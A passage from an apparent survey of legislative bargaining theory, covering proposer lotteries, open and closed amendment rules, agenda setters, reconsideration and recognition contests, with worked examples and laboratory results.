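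| Draw without replacement, with repeated cycles | 61.1 | 57 |
| Draw without replacement, one cycle only | 55 | 55 |

Drawing without replacement restrains the first proposer more than an ordinary lottery does, but the difference is small in large committees. Kim calculated that, with patient members and repeated cycles, the difference is at most 2.8 units out of 100 in a committee of 19 and 0.75 in a committee of 99, whatever the voting threshold.

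The rule protects members less well once a draft has failed. In the committee of three, the second proposer keeps 86.5 units, compared with 70 under an ordinary lottery, because the first proposer will now accept very little in return for a vote. If first drafts often fail, for example because members misjudge one another, the rule could make the final division more unequal.

Under unanimity with a single cycle, the rule can make proposing first a disadvantage. With three members and δ at 0.9, Ana, the first proposer, has to give each colleague 45 of the 100 and keeps 10.

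In *One Bite at the Apple*, Kim (2017) tested the version with one cycle on 214 students at the University of California, Irvine. The students played in groups of three or seven, under majority rule or unanimity. The sum shrank by 20 per cent after each failed vote, so the theory predicts that the first proposer keeps 60 per cent of the sum under majority rule in both group sizes.

Under majority rule, student proposers most often gave money only to as many colleagues as they needed for a majority, and they tended to split it equally with them. Proposers therefore kept roughly half in groups of three and a quarter in groups of seven. According to Kim, first proposers kept less than in earlier experiments with an ordinary lottery. But this experiment didn't include an ordinary lottery for comparison, so the difference may have other causes.

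Under unanimity in groups of three, theory predicts that the first proposer gets only 20 per cent and the other two members get 40 per cent each. Yet only 48 of 882 proposals gave the proposer less than an equal share. Kim takes this as evidence that a concern for fairness does not explain why proposers usually take less than the theory predicts, because proposers who were both self-interested and fair-minded should have taken between 20 per cent and one third. This reasoning holds only if the students understood how weak the proposer's position was.

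Students also treated failed proposers worse than the theory predicts. In groups of three under majority rule, the first proposer's vote should take the smallest share to win in round two. Yet 30 of the 36 second-round proposals that gave one member almost nothing left out the first proposer. In a separate treatment, where chance alone decided which member could not propose, students left that member out of 46 per cent of such proposals. Kim concludes that the students were partly retaliating. A member whose proposal fails can thus expect very little in practice too, which gives her a reason to make an acceptable first offer.

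### Testing predictability in the laboratory

Ali and Bernheim, who helped prove the predictability theorem, later tested it with Agranov and Palfrey. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* reports their experiments with 195 students at Irvine and 72 at Caltech. Groups of three divided a fixed prize by majority vote, and the prize did not shrink if agreement was delayed.

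In the main games, students had up to three rounds and got nothing if all three proposals failed. The Irvine sessions used three versions, which differed in what students learned about the next proposer before they voted. In the first they learned nothing, in the second they learned the name of one member who would not propose next, and in the third they learned who the next proposer would be. Caltech students played only the third version.

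The table shows the first proposer's share of the prize when the first proposal passed. It covers the second half of each session, after students had gained experience.

| Students | What members know about the next proposer | Predicted share | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irvine | Nothing | 67% | 41% |
| Irvine | It will not be the current proposer | 54% | 43% |
| Irvine | It will not be one particular colleague | 92% | 44% |
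| Irvine | Who it will be | 100% | 43% |
| Caltech | Who it will be | 100% | 50% |

At Irvine, first proposers got between 41 and 44 per cent, regardless of how much members knew about who would propose next. The theory predicts that the first proposer's share will differ by 33 percentage points between when members have no information and when they know the next proposer, but the observed difference was less than 2 points.

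Shorter games help to explain why. The researchers set the fallbacks in these games at roughly what students would expect if they had correctly worked out the later rounds of the three-round game. In the one-round game, the proposer and one colleague had fallbacks of 5 per cent of the prize and the other colleague had 90 per cent, so it was easy to see which colleague would accept a smaller share. First proposers kept 70 per cent at Caltech and 61 per cent at Irvine, compared with a prediction of 95.

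In the two-round game, everyone knew both proposers from the start. Each proposer had a fallback of 5 per cent, and the third member had one of 90 per cent. The second proposer would leave the third member out, so the first proposer should be able to win the third member's vote for nothing. The students had to think one step ahead to see this, and many at Irvine didn't. When first proposers there offered money to only one colleague, they chose the second proposer almost two thirds of the time, although she was in the stronger position. At Caltech, first proposers made this mistake in 12 per cent of such offers. First proposers kept 60 per cent at Caltech and 50 per cent at Irvine, although the theory predicts 100 per cent.

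In the three-round game with a different, named successor, Irvine students chose the stronger colleague 46 per cent of the time, which is little better than guessing. Caltech students did so 25 per cent of the time.

Voters had trouble recognising their own weakness too. In the one-round game, members in a weak position were much more willing to accept a given offer than members in a strong one. In the three-round games at Irvine, that difference disappeared. Voters instead became more likely to reject unequal proposals, even holding their own share constant. Inequality had no such effect in the one-round game, so the researchers attribute the change to the longer game's complexity. On this account, voters who can't work out what they could get by waiting judge an offer partly by whether it looks fair.

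Proposers then have a selfish reason to make equal offers. Suppose Ana has no idea what Ben will accept, so an offer of a fraction x of the total passes with probability x. If she expects nothing after a rejection, her average payoff is x(1 − x), which is highest when she offers Ben half. In the experiment, the researchers estimated the most profitable proposal from students' actual votes. At Irvine, that proposal gave the proposer 73 per cent in the one-round game, 59 in the two-round game and 51 in the three-round game. At Caltech, the figures were 76, 69 and 53 per cent.

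These results weaken the practical case against rotation. Naming the next proposer helps the current one only if enough of the others realise that they would get nothing in the next round, and she can count on them to vote accordingly. Among inexperienced negotiators, rotation may therefore do little of the harm that the theorem predicts, and keeping the next proposer's identity unknown may do little to limit the current proposer's power.

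Legislators who know the procedure well or have staff to advise them might reason further ahead than students do. Caltech students came somewhat closer to the theory in every game, but even they kept only half the prize in the three-round game. Because they always knew who would propose next in that game, the experiments can't show whether skilled negotiators gain anything from that knowledge.

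## Letting other members amend the draft

Every rule so far has restrained Ana through what would happen if her draft failed. An open rule also lets another member propose an amendment before the vote.

### One amender, drawn at random

Under Baron and Ferejohn's open rule, a randomly drawn second member either sends Ana's draft to a vote or proposes a rival draft. If Ana's draft goes to a vote and fails, the committee starts again by drawing a proposer from all its members. If there is a rival, the members choose between the two drafts, and the winner goes into the next round, where somebody else can amend it. Both outcomes delay agreement by another round.

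Suppose Ana offers Ben a share and Clara nothing. Let V be the fraction of the total that a member can expect once her own draft is under consideration. If Ben is drawn, he could replace Ana's draft with his own and expect V a round later, which is worth δV now. Ana must therefore offer him δV to get him to call the vote.

If the draw picks Clara, she proposes a draft that gives Ben the same amount, keeps the rest and leaves Ana with nothing. The model assumes that an indifferent member votes for the amendment, so Clara's draft wins. Ana is now the member left out. In the next round she has an even chance of amending Clara's draft, which would be worth δV to her, and otherwise she gets nothing. Therefore

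V = ½(1 − δV) + ½δ × ½δV, so V = 2/(4 + 2δ − δ²).

The table compares this with the closed rule for 100 units and δ at 0.9.

| | Closed rule | Open rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shares if the first draft passes | 70, 30, 0 | 63.9, 36.1, 0 |
| Chance that the first draft passes | 100% | 50% |
| What the first proposer can expect | 70 | 40.1 |
| What each other member can expect, on average | 15 | 25.4 |
| Value of the agreement after delay | 100 | 90.9 |

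The open rule cuts the first proposer's advantage over the others from 55 units to about 15. Most of the cut comes from the risk that Clara will replace the draft, because Ana gives up only 6 more units if the draft passes. The final division is still very unequal, but the first proposer often doesn't get the largest share. The group also loses 9 units, on average, to delay.

Ana could avoid the risk by giving Clara enough to win her support too. That would leave Ana with 27.9 units for certain, less than the 40.1 she can expect if she gives a share only to Ben. When members are less patient, with δ at 0.5, the proposer gives each colleague 25 and keeps 50, and the draft passes at once. Under the closed rule she would keep 83⅓ and leave one colleague with nothing.

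In larger committees too, an impatient proposer pays every colleague, while a patient one pays fewer. In Baron and Ferejohn's solution, the proposer always pays at least half of the other members, so a draft has at least an even chance of reaching a vote. Primo (2007), in *A comment on Baron and Ferejohn (1989)*, showed that an amender can choose her partners in several ways, each supporting a different equilibrium with slightly different payoffs.

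### Calling a vote and voting yes

In *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, Britz and Gersbach (2026) point out that a member needs a smaller share to vote for a draft than to send it to a vote. Baron and Ferejohn had assumed that a member who would do one would also do the other. A member with the chance to amend can replace the draft with her own, so she will send it to a vote only if it gives her as much as replacing it would. Once someone else has called the vote, voting no can at most send the committee back to the start, where she has only a 1/n chance of proposing.

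A proposer can use this difference by giving a few colleagues enough to call a vote, others just enough to vote yes, and the rest nothing. In a committee of 51 very patient members dividing 100 units, she gives 5.4 units each to seven colleagues and 2 units each to another 18. She keeps 26.9 units, and the other 25 members get nothing.

Only seven of the proposer's 50 colleagues would let this draft go to a vote, so anyone else who gets the floor will amend it. Paying an eighth colleague the higher price would raise the chance of a vote from 14 to 16 per cent, which is worth about 0.50 units to her. But she would have to pay that colleague 3.4 units more whenever the vote took place, or 0.55 units on average. She stops at seven because this is more than she would gain.

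For patient committees of nine or more, Britz and Gersbach proved that the number of colleagues who would call a vote, k, is the whole number that satisfies

k² − k ≤ n ≤ k² + k,

which is close to the square root of n. A draft reaches a vote with probability k/(n − 1) in each round, so agreement takes (n − 1 − k)/k extra rounds on average. In committees of seven or fewer, half of the other members would call a vote, as Baron and Ferejohn predicted.

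The next table applies Britz and Gersbach's equations to very patient members. The third column shows what the proposer would keep if she gave half of her colleagues enough to persuade them to call a vote.

| Members | Proposer keeps, closed rule | Proposer keeps, open rule, if half would call a vote | Proposer keeps, open rule, in equilibrium | Colleagues who would call a vote | Average delay in rounds |
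|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 41.2 | 41.2 | 2 | 1 |
| 9 | 55.6 | 26.5 | 32.9 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 51 | 51 | 5.6 | 26.9 | 7 | 6.1 |
| 101 | 50.5 | 2.9 | 25.9 | 10 | 9 |

Under the earlier assumption, an open rule would almost eliminate the proposer's advantage over her partners in a large legislature. With the correction, it only halves the share a successful proposer keeps. The first proposer can expect much less than that share, because her draft will probably not pass. In the committee of 51, she can expect 5.4 units, compared with about 1.9 for each of the others.

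Very patient members lose almost nothing from delay, but others can lose more from it than they gain from wider sharing. With 51 members and δ at 0.5, an open rule delays agreement by an average of four rounds and reduces its expected value from 100 units to 33. The first proposer can expect 9.6 units instead of 75.5, and the other members 0.47 units each instead of 0.49, so everybody would prefer the closed rule.

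These results concern one family of simple strategies, and Britz and Gersbach do not rule out other stationary equilibria. In most of their analysis, an amendment replaces the draft without a vote between the two, but they show that equilibria of this simpler game carry over to the original. An earlier paper by Gersbach and Fahrenberger, *Legislative Process with Open Rules*, also found that Baron and Ferejohn's equilibrium does not always hold and that large legislatures tend to have costly delays.

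Small groups share more equally and agree sooner, so Britz and Gersbach suggest that a large legislature could let a small, representative committee draft the division of money under an open rule, then vote on the result under a closed rule. This would work only if the committee's members represented the whole legislature. Otherwise, they could share the money among themselves and just enough outsiders to pass the bill.

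### Amenders known in advance

The random draw makes Ana uncertain about whom she has to satisfy. Ali and colleagues studied what happens if members know one round ahead who will propose and who will be able to amend. Under a closed rule, this predictability lets the first proposer take everything.

Suppose k members must each let a draft through before it can go to a vote. Any of them can propose a rival instead and take over the proposer's position a round later. If v is the proposer's share, each amender therefore wants δv, and the proposer keeps what remains:

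v = 1 − kδv, so v = 1/(1 + δk).

Each amender gets δ/(1 + δk), everyone else gets nothing, and the draft passes without delay. For a committee of five with δ at 0.9, the formula gives these shares:

| Members who must let the draft through | Proposer keeps | Each amender gets | Members who get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.6 | 47.4 | 3 |
| 2 | 35.7 | 32.1 | 2 |
| 3 | 27.0 | 24.3 | 1 |
| 4 | 21.7 | 19.6 | 0 |

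With one amender, the proposer and the amender divide the money about equally, as they would if they were bargaining alone. The proposer's share does not depend on the size of the committee, and it approaches one half as members become very patient.

Compared with an amender known in advance, a random amender leaves the proposer with more in a small committee but less in a large one. With three very patient members, the proposer keeps 60 units if her draft survives a random amender, but only 50 if everyone knows who the amender will be. With 51 members, she keeps 26.9 units in the first case and 50 in the second. A large committee that wants its proposer to share widely can therefore draw the amender at random after she has written the draft, although this causes more delay.

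Requiring every other member to accept the draft brings the shares close to equal even when the order is known. It also lets each member hold up the draft, which is the usual objection to unanimity. In the model nobody does so, because the proposer knows exactly what each colleague will accept.

### Limits on how far an amendment can go

The near-equal division depends on amenders being free to rewrite the draft. Ali and colleagues also considered a rule that keeps amendments close to the original. Under this rule, the changes in members' shares, counting gains and losses alike, can total at most ε. A unit that moves from Ana to Ben counts twice, once as her loss and once as his gain, so an amendment can take at most ε/2 from her.

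Even if all the other members must let the draft through, there is provably an equilibrium in which the first proposer keeps 1 − ε/2 of the total after one round's delay. If ε is 10 units out of 100, Ana, the first proposer, keeps 95. A series of small amendments would not help her colleagues, because every amendment must stay within ε of her original draft. The proof does not rule out other equilibria.

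Ali and colleagues had in mind germaneness rules, which require an amendment to be relevant to the bill. The US House of Representatives and about three quarters of state legislatures have them. For example, an amendment in the House may not introduce a new subject or make a temporary provision permanent. Ali and colleagues conclude that the Senate's procedure, which they describe as open to any amendment, is better at limiting a proposer's power.

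That conclusion depends on treating germaneness as a limit on how much money an amendment can move. An amendment that shifted half of a road budget from one district to another would exceed a small ε but still be about roads. The theorem therefore fits a cap on the size of changes better than a rule about subject matter. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of modelling germaneness might lead to different results.

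### Open and closed rules in the laboratory

Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer (2003) ran the first experiment to compare the closed and open rules. Students at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University divided $25 in groups of five by majority vote. The sum shrank by 20 per cent with each new round. Four groups used the closed rule and four used the open rule, and most groups played 15 games. A die roll determined whose proposal the group considered, and under the open rule a second roll determined who could amend it.

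The theory predicts that under the closed rule, the proposer keeps $17 and gives two colleagues $4 each. Under the open rule, it predicts that she keeps $13 and gives two colleagues $6 each, and that her draft has an even chance of passing in the first round.

Students at first shared the money in much the same way under both rules, but by the last five games, proposers typically asked for $9 to $10 under the closed rule and $6 to $7 under the open one. The table shows how they treated the two members with the lowest shares in those games.

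| First-round proposals | Closed rule | Open rule |
|---|---|---|
| Two members got little or nothing | 65% | 4% |
| One member got little or nothing | 4% | 44% |
| Everyone got at least $4 | 29% | 40% |

Proposers learned under the closed rule that they could ignore two colleagues without risk, but under the open rule either of those colleagues might get the floor. Students who were offered less than $4 amended the draft in all 35 cases. Since most proposers paid at least three colleagues, drafts passed more often than predicted. About 25 per cent failed in the first round, instead of the predicted 50 per cent, and in the last five games only 13 per cent failed. Under the closed rule, 4 per cent failed.

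Fréchette and colleagues calculated that sharing widely made sense given how little proposers asked for. Under the open rule, proposers who paid three or four colleagues earned just over $6.10 on average. Paying only two would have earned about $5, because proposers who did so kept only $8.48. Paying two and keeping the predicted $13 would have been better than either, since an even chance of $13 is worth $6.50, but students rarely left two members out.

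Students also judged offers by a simpler standard than the theory predicts. They usually accepted $5, an equal share, under either rule. In theory, a vote should cost less than $5 under the closed rule and more than $5 under the open rule, so the gap between the two rules was narrower than predicted among members who received a share.

More practice might widen the gap. In a second experiment, which used only the closed rule, students played 25 games alongside a graduate student who was programmed to make increasingly selfish proposals. In the last three games, proposers asked for an average of $12.05, compared with $9.22 at the end of the first experiment. The researchers did not run a similar test of the open rule, so it is unclear whether proposers would also learn to demand more under that rule.

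In the proposals that passed in the first experiment, the proposer's average share was $8.30 under the closed rule and $6.21 under the open rule. Adding a randomly chosen amender therefore cut what the proposer took above an equal share of $5 by more than 60 per cent. It also delayed about a quarter of the games, and each delay lost at least a fifth of the money, or roughly 5 per cent of the total across all games. For a group of five, that is a substantial extra restraint on the proposer for a modest loss. A legislature of 51 or 101 members can't be sure of the same result, because the longer delays that Britz and Gersbach predict arise only in committees larger than the ones in this experiment.

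## When each passed proposal becomes the new default

In the models so far, the committee stops once it passes a proposal. But many legislatures can return to a question they have settled. A tax law, for example, stays in force only until the legislature passes another one. Each vote therefore also sets the default, or reversion point, for the next one.

Suppose Ana makes every proposal in a committee of three, and 100 units are currently split equally between Ben and Clara. Ana first proposes 40 for herself, 60 for Ben and nothing for Clara. Ben gains 10 units and votes yes. Ana then proposes 99 for herself and 1 for Clara, who now has nothing and also votes yes. Ana has gone from nothing to 99 units in two votes, each won by a majority.

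She can do this because majority preferences over divisions of money run in cycles, so some majority always prefers another division to the current one. In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that when policies have at least two dimensions, such as spending on schools and spending on roads, whoever controls the agenda can typically use such cycles to lead voters from any policy to any other through a series of majority votes.

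McKelvey assumed that voters are short-sighted and compare each proposal only with the current default. Ben did this when he took the extra 10 units, although he could have foreseen that Ana would drop him next.

### A setter who adapts to each vote

Foresight protects voters less than one might expect. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) studied a single agenda setter who faces far-sighted voters for a fixed number of rounds known to everyone. Only the default left after the last round takes effect. The setter chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote and can't commit to future proposals.

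In their example, the setter, here called Ana, has no vote. Ben, Clara and Dan choose among four policies by majority.

| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (setter) | W | X | Y | Z |
| Ben | Z | W | X | Y |
| Clara | X | Y | Z | W |
| Dan | Y | Z | W | X |

W beats X, X beats Y and Y beats Z, each by two votes to one. Z beats W unanimously, which completes the cycle. Y also beats W, and Z beats X.

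Suppose the default is Z, Ana's last choice, and there are three rounds. Working backwards:

- In round three, Ana proposes her favourite among the policies that beat the default. A default of Z therefore leads to Y, Y leads to X, and X leads to W.
- In round two, with Z still the default, a no vote leads to Y. If Ana proposes Y now and it passes, she will replace it with X in round three. Voters are really choosing between X and Y, and Ben and Clara prefer X.
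- In round one, a no vote therefore leads to X. If Ana proposes Y and it passes, she has two more rounds to move from Y to X and from X to W. The real choice is between W and X, and Ben and Dan prefer W.

Ana gets W, although all three voters prefer Z and would have been better off if the committee had never met. They can't keep Z because Clara and Dan would vote to replace it with Y in the last round. Ben votes for a proposal that leads to W because the alternative is X, which he likes less.

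Ana would do worse if she had to announce all her proposals in advance, because she could no longer adapt them to each vote. Ali and colleagues, citing work by Shepsle and Weingast, show that she could then get only X.

Ali and colleagues call a decision manipulable if, for every policy except the setter's favourite, some other policy is better for both her and a majority of voters. They proved that, with enough rounds, the setter gets her favourite policy from every starting point if and only if the decision is manipulable. For example, if a majority preferred X to both W and Z, Ana could never move the committee beyond X.

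Dividing money is always manipulable, because Ana can take one voter's share and use part of it to make everyone else better off. If a proposal needs q of n votes, not counting Ana's, she can take everything in at most n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up. The maximum is three rounds under simple majority, whether there are 5 voters or 101, and five rounds if 80 of 100 voters must agree.

Policies with three or more dimensions are also almost always manipulable if voters judge a policy by its distance from their ideal. But when policies lie on a single line, the setter can't improve on any policy between the median voter's ideal and her own. In the earlier budget committee, whose members' ideals are 10, 50 and 90, a permanent setter who wants 90 can move a default of 20 to 80 in one round, and further rounds don't help her.

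A setter can get around this limit by attaching money to the bill, because the whole package becomes manipulable once she can redistribute money among voters. In equilibrium she doesn't have to pay anyone, since the possibility of redistribution is enough to divide the voters.

When the setter is permanent, these results do not require the default to change after each passed proposal. Ali and colleagues proved that she gets the same outcome if the first proposal to pass ends the deliberations, provided the number of rounds is fixed.

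### Removing the deadline

The setter's power depends on the deadline. Suppose there is no deadline, and bargaining ends only when Ana leaves the default alone or voters reject a proposal. In the four-policy example, if X is the default, Ana can still replace it with W. If Y is the default, a majority will therefore reject X, because they know that X leads to W and they prefer Y to W. If Z is the default, Ana can get only as far as Y.

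| Default | One round | Two rounds | Three or more rounds | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | Y | X | W | Y |
| Y | X | W | W | Y |
| X | W | W | W | W |
| W | W | W | W | W |

Ana can credibly promise to stop at X only if a deadline leaves no time to change it. A setter may therefore gain from creating a deadline, for instance by attaching her proposal to a bill that the legislature must pass by a certain date.

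Diermeier and Fong (2011), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, found that unlimited reconsideration can also protect voters when the committee divides money. In their main example, Ana is a permanent setter who also votes. Ana and Ben each have 3 of ten indivisible units, Clara has 4, and a majority can change the division.

If the committee votes only once, Ana gives Ben 3 for his vote, keeps 7 and leaves Clara with nothing. If Ana can keep making proposals, Ben should reject that division even though it gives him as much as he has now. Once it became the default, Clara would have nothing to lose, and Ana could take all ten units with Clara's vote. Ben therefore insists that Clara also get at least 3, so the best Ana can do is keep 4 and give the others 3 each.

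| Number of rounds | Ana | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Two, with a known deadline | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| No limit | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The middle row follows from the first. If Ana's first proposal fails, Clara will get nothing in the final round, so she has no reason to reject a proposal that gives Ana everything now.

Ben protects Clara's share purely out of self-interest. This protection has limits, however:

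- It depends on where bargaining starts. If the initial shares were 3, 0 and 7, there would be an equilibrium in which Ana takes all ten units, because Ben starts with nothing.
- In larger committees it doesn't cover everyone. With five members whose initial shares are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, one equilibrium gives the setter 4 units, three voters 2 each and the last voter nothing. In a single vote the setter would keep 7.
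- Diermeier and Fong assume that the setter can reconsider often and that the units can't be divided further. They describe this second assumption as critical to their main results.
- The members don't randomise. In a 2008 draft, Diermeier and Fong also found equilibria in which the setter chooses her partners at random and eventually takes everything. They argue that these equilibria disappear if members must first vote on whether to reopen the question.

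The right model depends on the kind of decision. Ali and colleagues have in mind policies for a particular date, such as next year's budget, which a legislature can't keep negotiating after the year ends. Diermeier and Fong have in mind taxes and benefit programmes that stay in force until somebody changes them.

### The member who proposes last

Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo (2006), in *The Power of the Last Word in Legislative Policy Making*, found that giving other members a turn to propose can transfer a setter's power to whoever proposes last instead of restraining it. They assume an odd number of members, at least five, who know the number of rounds and the order of proposers. As in the four-policy example, only the policy in force at the end counts.

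They mainly study local projects, each of which benefits one member and costs everybody money. Suppose Ana, Ben, Clara, Dan and Eve each have a project that is worth 12 units to its owner and costs every member, including the owner, about 2. The costs differ slightly so that nobody is ever indifferent. If all five passed, each member would be about 2 units better off than if none did.

If Eve made the only proposal and the default was no projects, she would combine her project with two others. The three owners would gain about 6 each, and the other two members would lose about 6 each.

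Now let every member propose once, with Eve last. Only Eve's project passes. She gains about 10, and the others lose about 2 each.

This happens because, in the last round, Eve can pass a package with her own project and at most two others, whatever the default is by then. At least two members will therefore pay for other people's projects without getting their own. In earlier rounds, these two and Eve, who together form a majority, prefer Eve's project alone to a larger package. Once someone proposes Eve's project alone, no other package that could result from the last round can replace it. With enough earlier proposers, at least one of them has a reason to propose it.

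Bernheim and colleagues proved that this happens whenever more than a bare majority of members propose, or when the last proposer also has an earlier turn. Giving more members a turn can therefore increase inequality, and the order of the earlier proposers doesn't matter. Everyone except Eve would be better off if the group never met.

### A new proposer every year

In these examples, nobody receives anything until the final round. In *A Three-Player Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Game* (2004), Kalandrakis studied a three-member committee that divides a new sum every year and has no final year. Each year, a lottery picks one member to propose a division. If the proposal fails, last year's division applies again.

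Diermeier and Fong summarise the result that there are stationary equilibria in which, in the long run, every proposer takes everything. Suppose Ana took all 100 units last year and Ben proposes this year. Ana would vote against any cut to her share, but Clara gets nothing under the default, so Ben can win her vote without giving her anything. Next year's proposer can do the same to Ben.

Ben protected the other members' shares when Ana was the permanent setter, but Clara has a reason not to. She may propose next year, and she will then want colleagues who will accept little in return for their votes. Suppose last year's division was 70 for Ana, 30 for Ben and nothing for Clara, and Ana now proposes to take everything. Clara gets nothing this year either way. If the proposal passes, Ben will also have nothing, and Clara could use his vote to take all 100 units if the lottery picks her next.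 If it fails, she would have to give up some of the units to win a vote, so she votes yes.

Equal recognition probabilities still give each member an expected share of one third each year in the long run. But the proposer receives all 100 units, compared with 66⅔ in the Baron–Ferejohn model with three patient members. In that model, the random draw restrains the proposer because a colleague who votes no can hope for a better division later. Here, a no vote keeps the default in place, and at least one colleague gets nothing from it.

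### When one option beats all the others

These results change if the committee chooses a single number instead of dividing money. The median member's ideal number is then a Condorcet winner, meaning an option that beats every other in a majority vote. Bernheim and colleagues proved that, in their procedure, a Condorcet winner always prevails if at least a bare majority of members can make proposals or if it is any proposer's favourite, so in both cases the last proposer has no special power.

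Gersbach and Valkanova studied random proposers in this setting. In their model, a large group chooses a point on a line over a fixed number of rounds, with a proposer drawn at random before each round. Only the point that wins the last round takes effect, and each person's loss is the square of the distance between that point and her ideal.

The budget committee with ideals of 10, 50 and 90 shows how this works with only two rounds. The default is 20, and the lottery first picks the member who wants 90. If she leaves the budget at 20, the next proposer will choose 20, 50 or 80, each with a one-in-three chance. Her average loss would be

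(70² + 40² + 10²)/3 = 2,200.

If she proposes 50 and it passes, nobody can move the budget again, and her loss is 40², or 1,600, because 50 is 40 units below the budget she wants. Proposing 60 would be worse for her, because the member who wants 10 could then move the budget to 40. She therefore proposes 50. By the same reasoning, the member who wants 10 also proposes 50, so the committee chooses 50 whoever proposes first.

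With only one random draw, the outcome could have been 20 or 80 instead. The second draw leads the first proposer to settle for the median, because an opponent might propose next.

The argument can fail when opinions are lopsided. Suppose the members' ideal budgets are 10, 85 and 90, and the default is 10. If the member who wants 10 proposes first, offering 85 would give her a loss of 75², or 5,625. She leaves the budget alone instead, because her one-in-three chance of proposing again and keeping it at 10 brings her average loss down to about 4,008.

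A strategy that relies on extreme proposers is less likely to succeed over more rounds, because the lottery must keep picking people at the same extreme. Gersbach and Valkanova showed that, under their assumptions, the median position has a more than 96.8 per cent chance of winning within six rounds. Two rounds guarantee that it wins if the first proposer or the initial default is not too extreme, or if the mean and median positions are close enough relative to the spread of opinion.

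Voters don't need to look ahead for this to work. Given the proposals people make in equilibrium, the same options win if everyone votes for the one closer to their own preference. Gersbach and Valkanova assume that everyone knows how opinions are distributed, and they leave small groups and cyclic majority preferences to future research.

### Which assumptions matter

The table puts the main results together.

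| Decision | Who proposes | Deadline | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | One permanent setter | Known | The setter takes everything | Ali and colleagues |
| Money in indivisible units | One permanent setter | None | Voters can protect one another's shares | Diermeier and Fong |
| Local projects | Several members in a known order | Known | Only the last proposer's project passes | Bernheim and colleagues |
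| Money, every year | A member drawn each year | None | Each proposer eventually takes everything | Kalandrakis |
| A point on a line | A person drawn each round | Known | The median usually wins within a few rounds | Gersbach and Valkanova |

The outcome depends most on whether legislators are dividing money or choosing a policy. The last two studies both use random proposers, but the one on money predicts the most unequal division possible, while the one on policy predicts a compromise. As with a fixed reversion point, a proposer can always look for another majority when dividing money, but not when moving a policy away from the median.

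For the same reason, a known rotation does little harm on a line. If two different members of the budget committee propose in turn, the result is 50 in every order, even if everyone knows the order in advance. A rotation prevents the same extreme member from proposing twice. A lottery allows this, and the member with an ideal of 10 in the lopsided committee was betting on it.

Removing the deadline helps voters against a permanent setter, but in Kalandrakis's model it doesn't help them when the setter changes. Ben defends Clara's share only because he will never get to propose. However, Diermeier and Fong argue that their main results still hold with some turnover of the setter, so an occasional change need not end this protection.

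Even an uncertain deadline may not protect voters for long. Ali and colleagues point out that a permanent setter can still take everything in most divisions of money if members learn three rounds ahead when bargaining will end.

The timing of the draw matters most when several members propose before a deadline. Bernheim and colleagues calculated how often the last proposer must get her way if all members are equally likely to propose but nobody does so twice in a row. For 101 members with projects of similar cost, their formulas give these minimum probabilities:

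| What members know in advance | Chance that only the last proposer's project passes |
|---|---|
| All three of the last proposers, and when bargaining ends | At least 99.5% |
| Only the next proposer, but they learn of the deadline two rounds before the last | At least 99% |
| Only the next proposer, and they learn of the deadline one round before the last | At least 49% |

Bernheim and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about the procedure could restrain the last proposer, whose power may disappear if members learn who will propose only when each round begins and bargaining can end without warning. They did not prove this. In Kalandrakis's committee, members never know who will propose next year, yet each proposer still ends up with everything, so uncertainty about the next proposer is not always enough.

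## Who controls the choice of proposer

Every lottery so far has been set outside the game, as if run by someone with no interest in the result. But in the committee of three with δ at 0.9, proposal power is worth 55 of the 100 units, so members have a reason to lobby for the role, win over the chair who assigns it, rewrite the rule or tamper with the draw.

### Competing for the role

In *Proposal power and majority rule in multilateral bargaining with costly recognition*, Yildirim (2007) replaced the lottery with a contest. Before each round, members choose how much effort to put into becoming the proposer, for example by lobbying a mediator or hiring experts, and more effort improves their chances. This effort is wasteful for the group because it adds nothing to the sum they divide.

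The contest for proposal power affects how much that power is worth. Members who expect to spend heavily on the next round's contest have less to gain from reaching that round, so they accept less for their votes now, which leaves more for the current proposer.

Suppose three equal members decide by majority, δ is 0.9, and each member's chance of proposing equals her share of the total effort. Let v be each member's expected payoff from a new round, minus the cost of her effort.

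- A vote costs 0.9v, so the proposer keeps 100 − 0.9v.
- A member who doesn't propose has an even chance of being the paid partner, so she expects 0.45v.
- The prize is the difference, 100 − 1.35v.
- Each member spends two ninths of the prize, because at that point one more unit of effort would add exactly one unit to her expected winnings.

Before the cost of effort, each member expects a third of the total. Therefore

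v = 33⅓ − (2/9)(100 − 1.35v),

which gives a v of 15.9. The table compares the three possible thresholds.

| Votes required | Proposer keeps, equal lottery | Proposer keeps, contest | Total effort | Each member expects, after effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 70 | 85.7 | 52.4 | 15.9 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | 16.7 | 27.8 |

Under majority rule, the contest to become proposer uses up more than half the money and makes the final division more unequal. A higher voting threshold leaves a smaller prize to fight over, so the threshold affects what equal members can expect on average, which it does not do in a free lottery. Yildirim proved that when members are identical, a higher threshold always reduces the waste, so unanimity wastes the least.

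A member who is slightly better at lobbying may gain nothing from it under majority rule. In one of Yildirim's examples, a unit of effort costs the three members 1, 1.02 and 1.05. The member with the lowest cost proposes 36 per cent of the time and is paid for their vote 23 per cent of the time, compared with 30 and 44 per cent for the member with the highest cost. All three expect the same 15.9 units because proposers avoid the more expensive votes, as they do when a lottery gives members unequal odds of proposing.

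The timing of the contest also affects how hard members compete. For two equal members with a discount factor (δ) of 0.9, Yildirim's formulas give a total effort of 9 units if they compete anew before every proposal. Total effort rises to 50 units if a single contest fixes their chances for the whole negotiation, because the winner also gains an advantage in every later round.

### Selling the role

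In the contest, a member who spends less than her rivals still has some chance of proposing. In *Recognition for sale*, Ali (2015) studied an auction in which the highest bidder always becomes the proposer and every member pays her bid, win or lose, as with bribes or favours. He proved that the first proposer takes everything under any voting rule that gives no member a veto.

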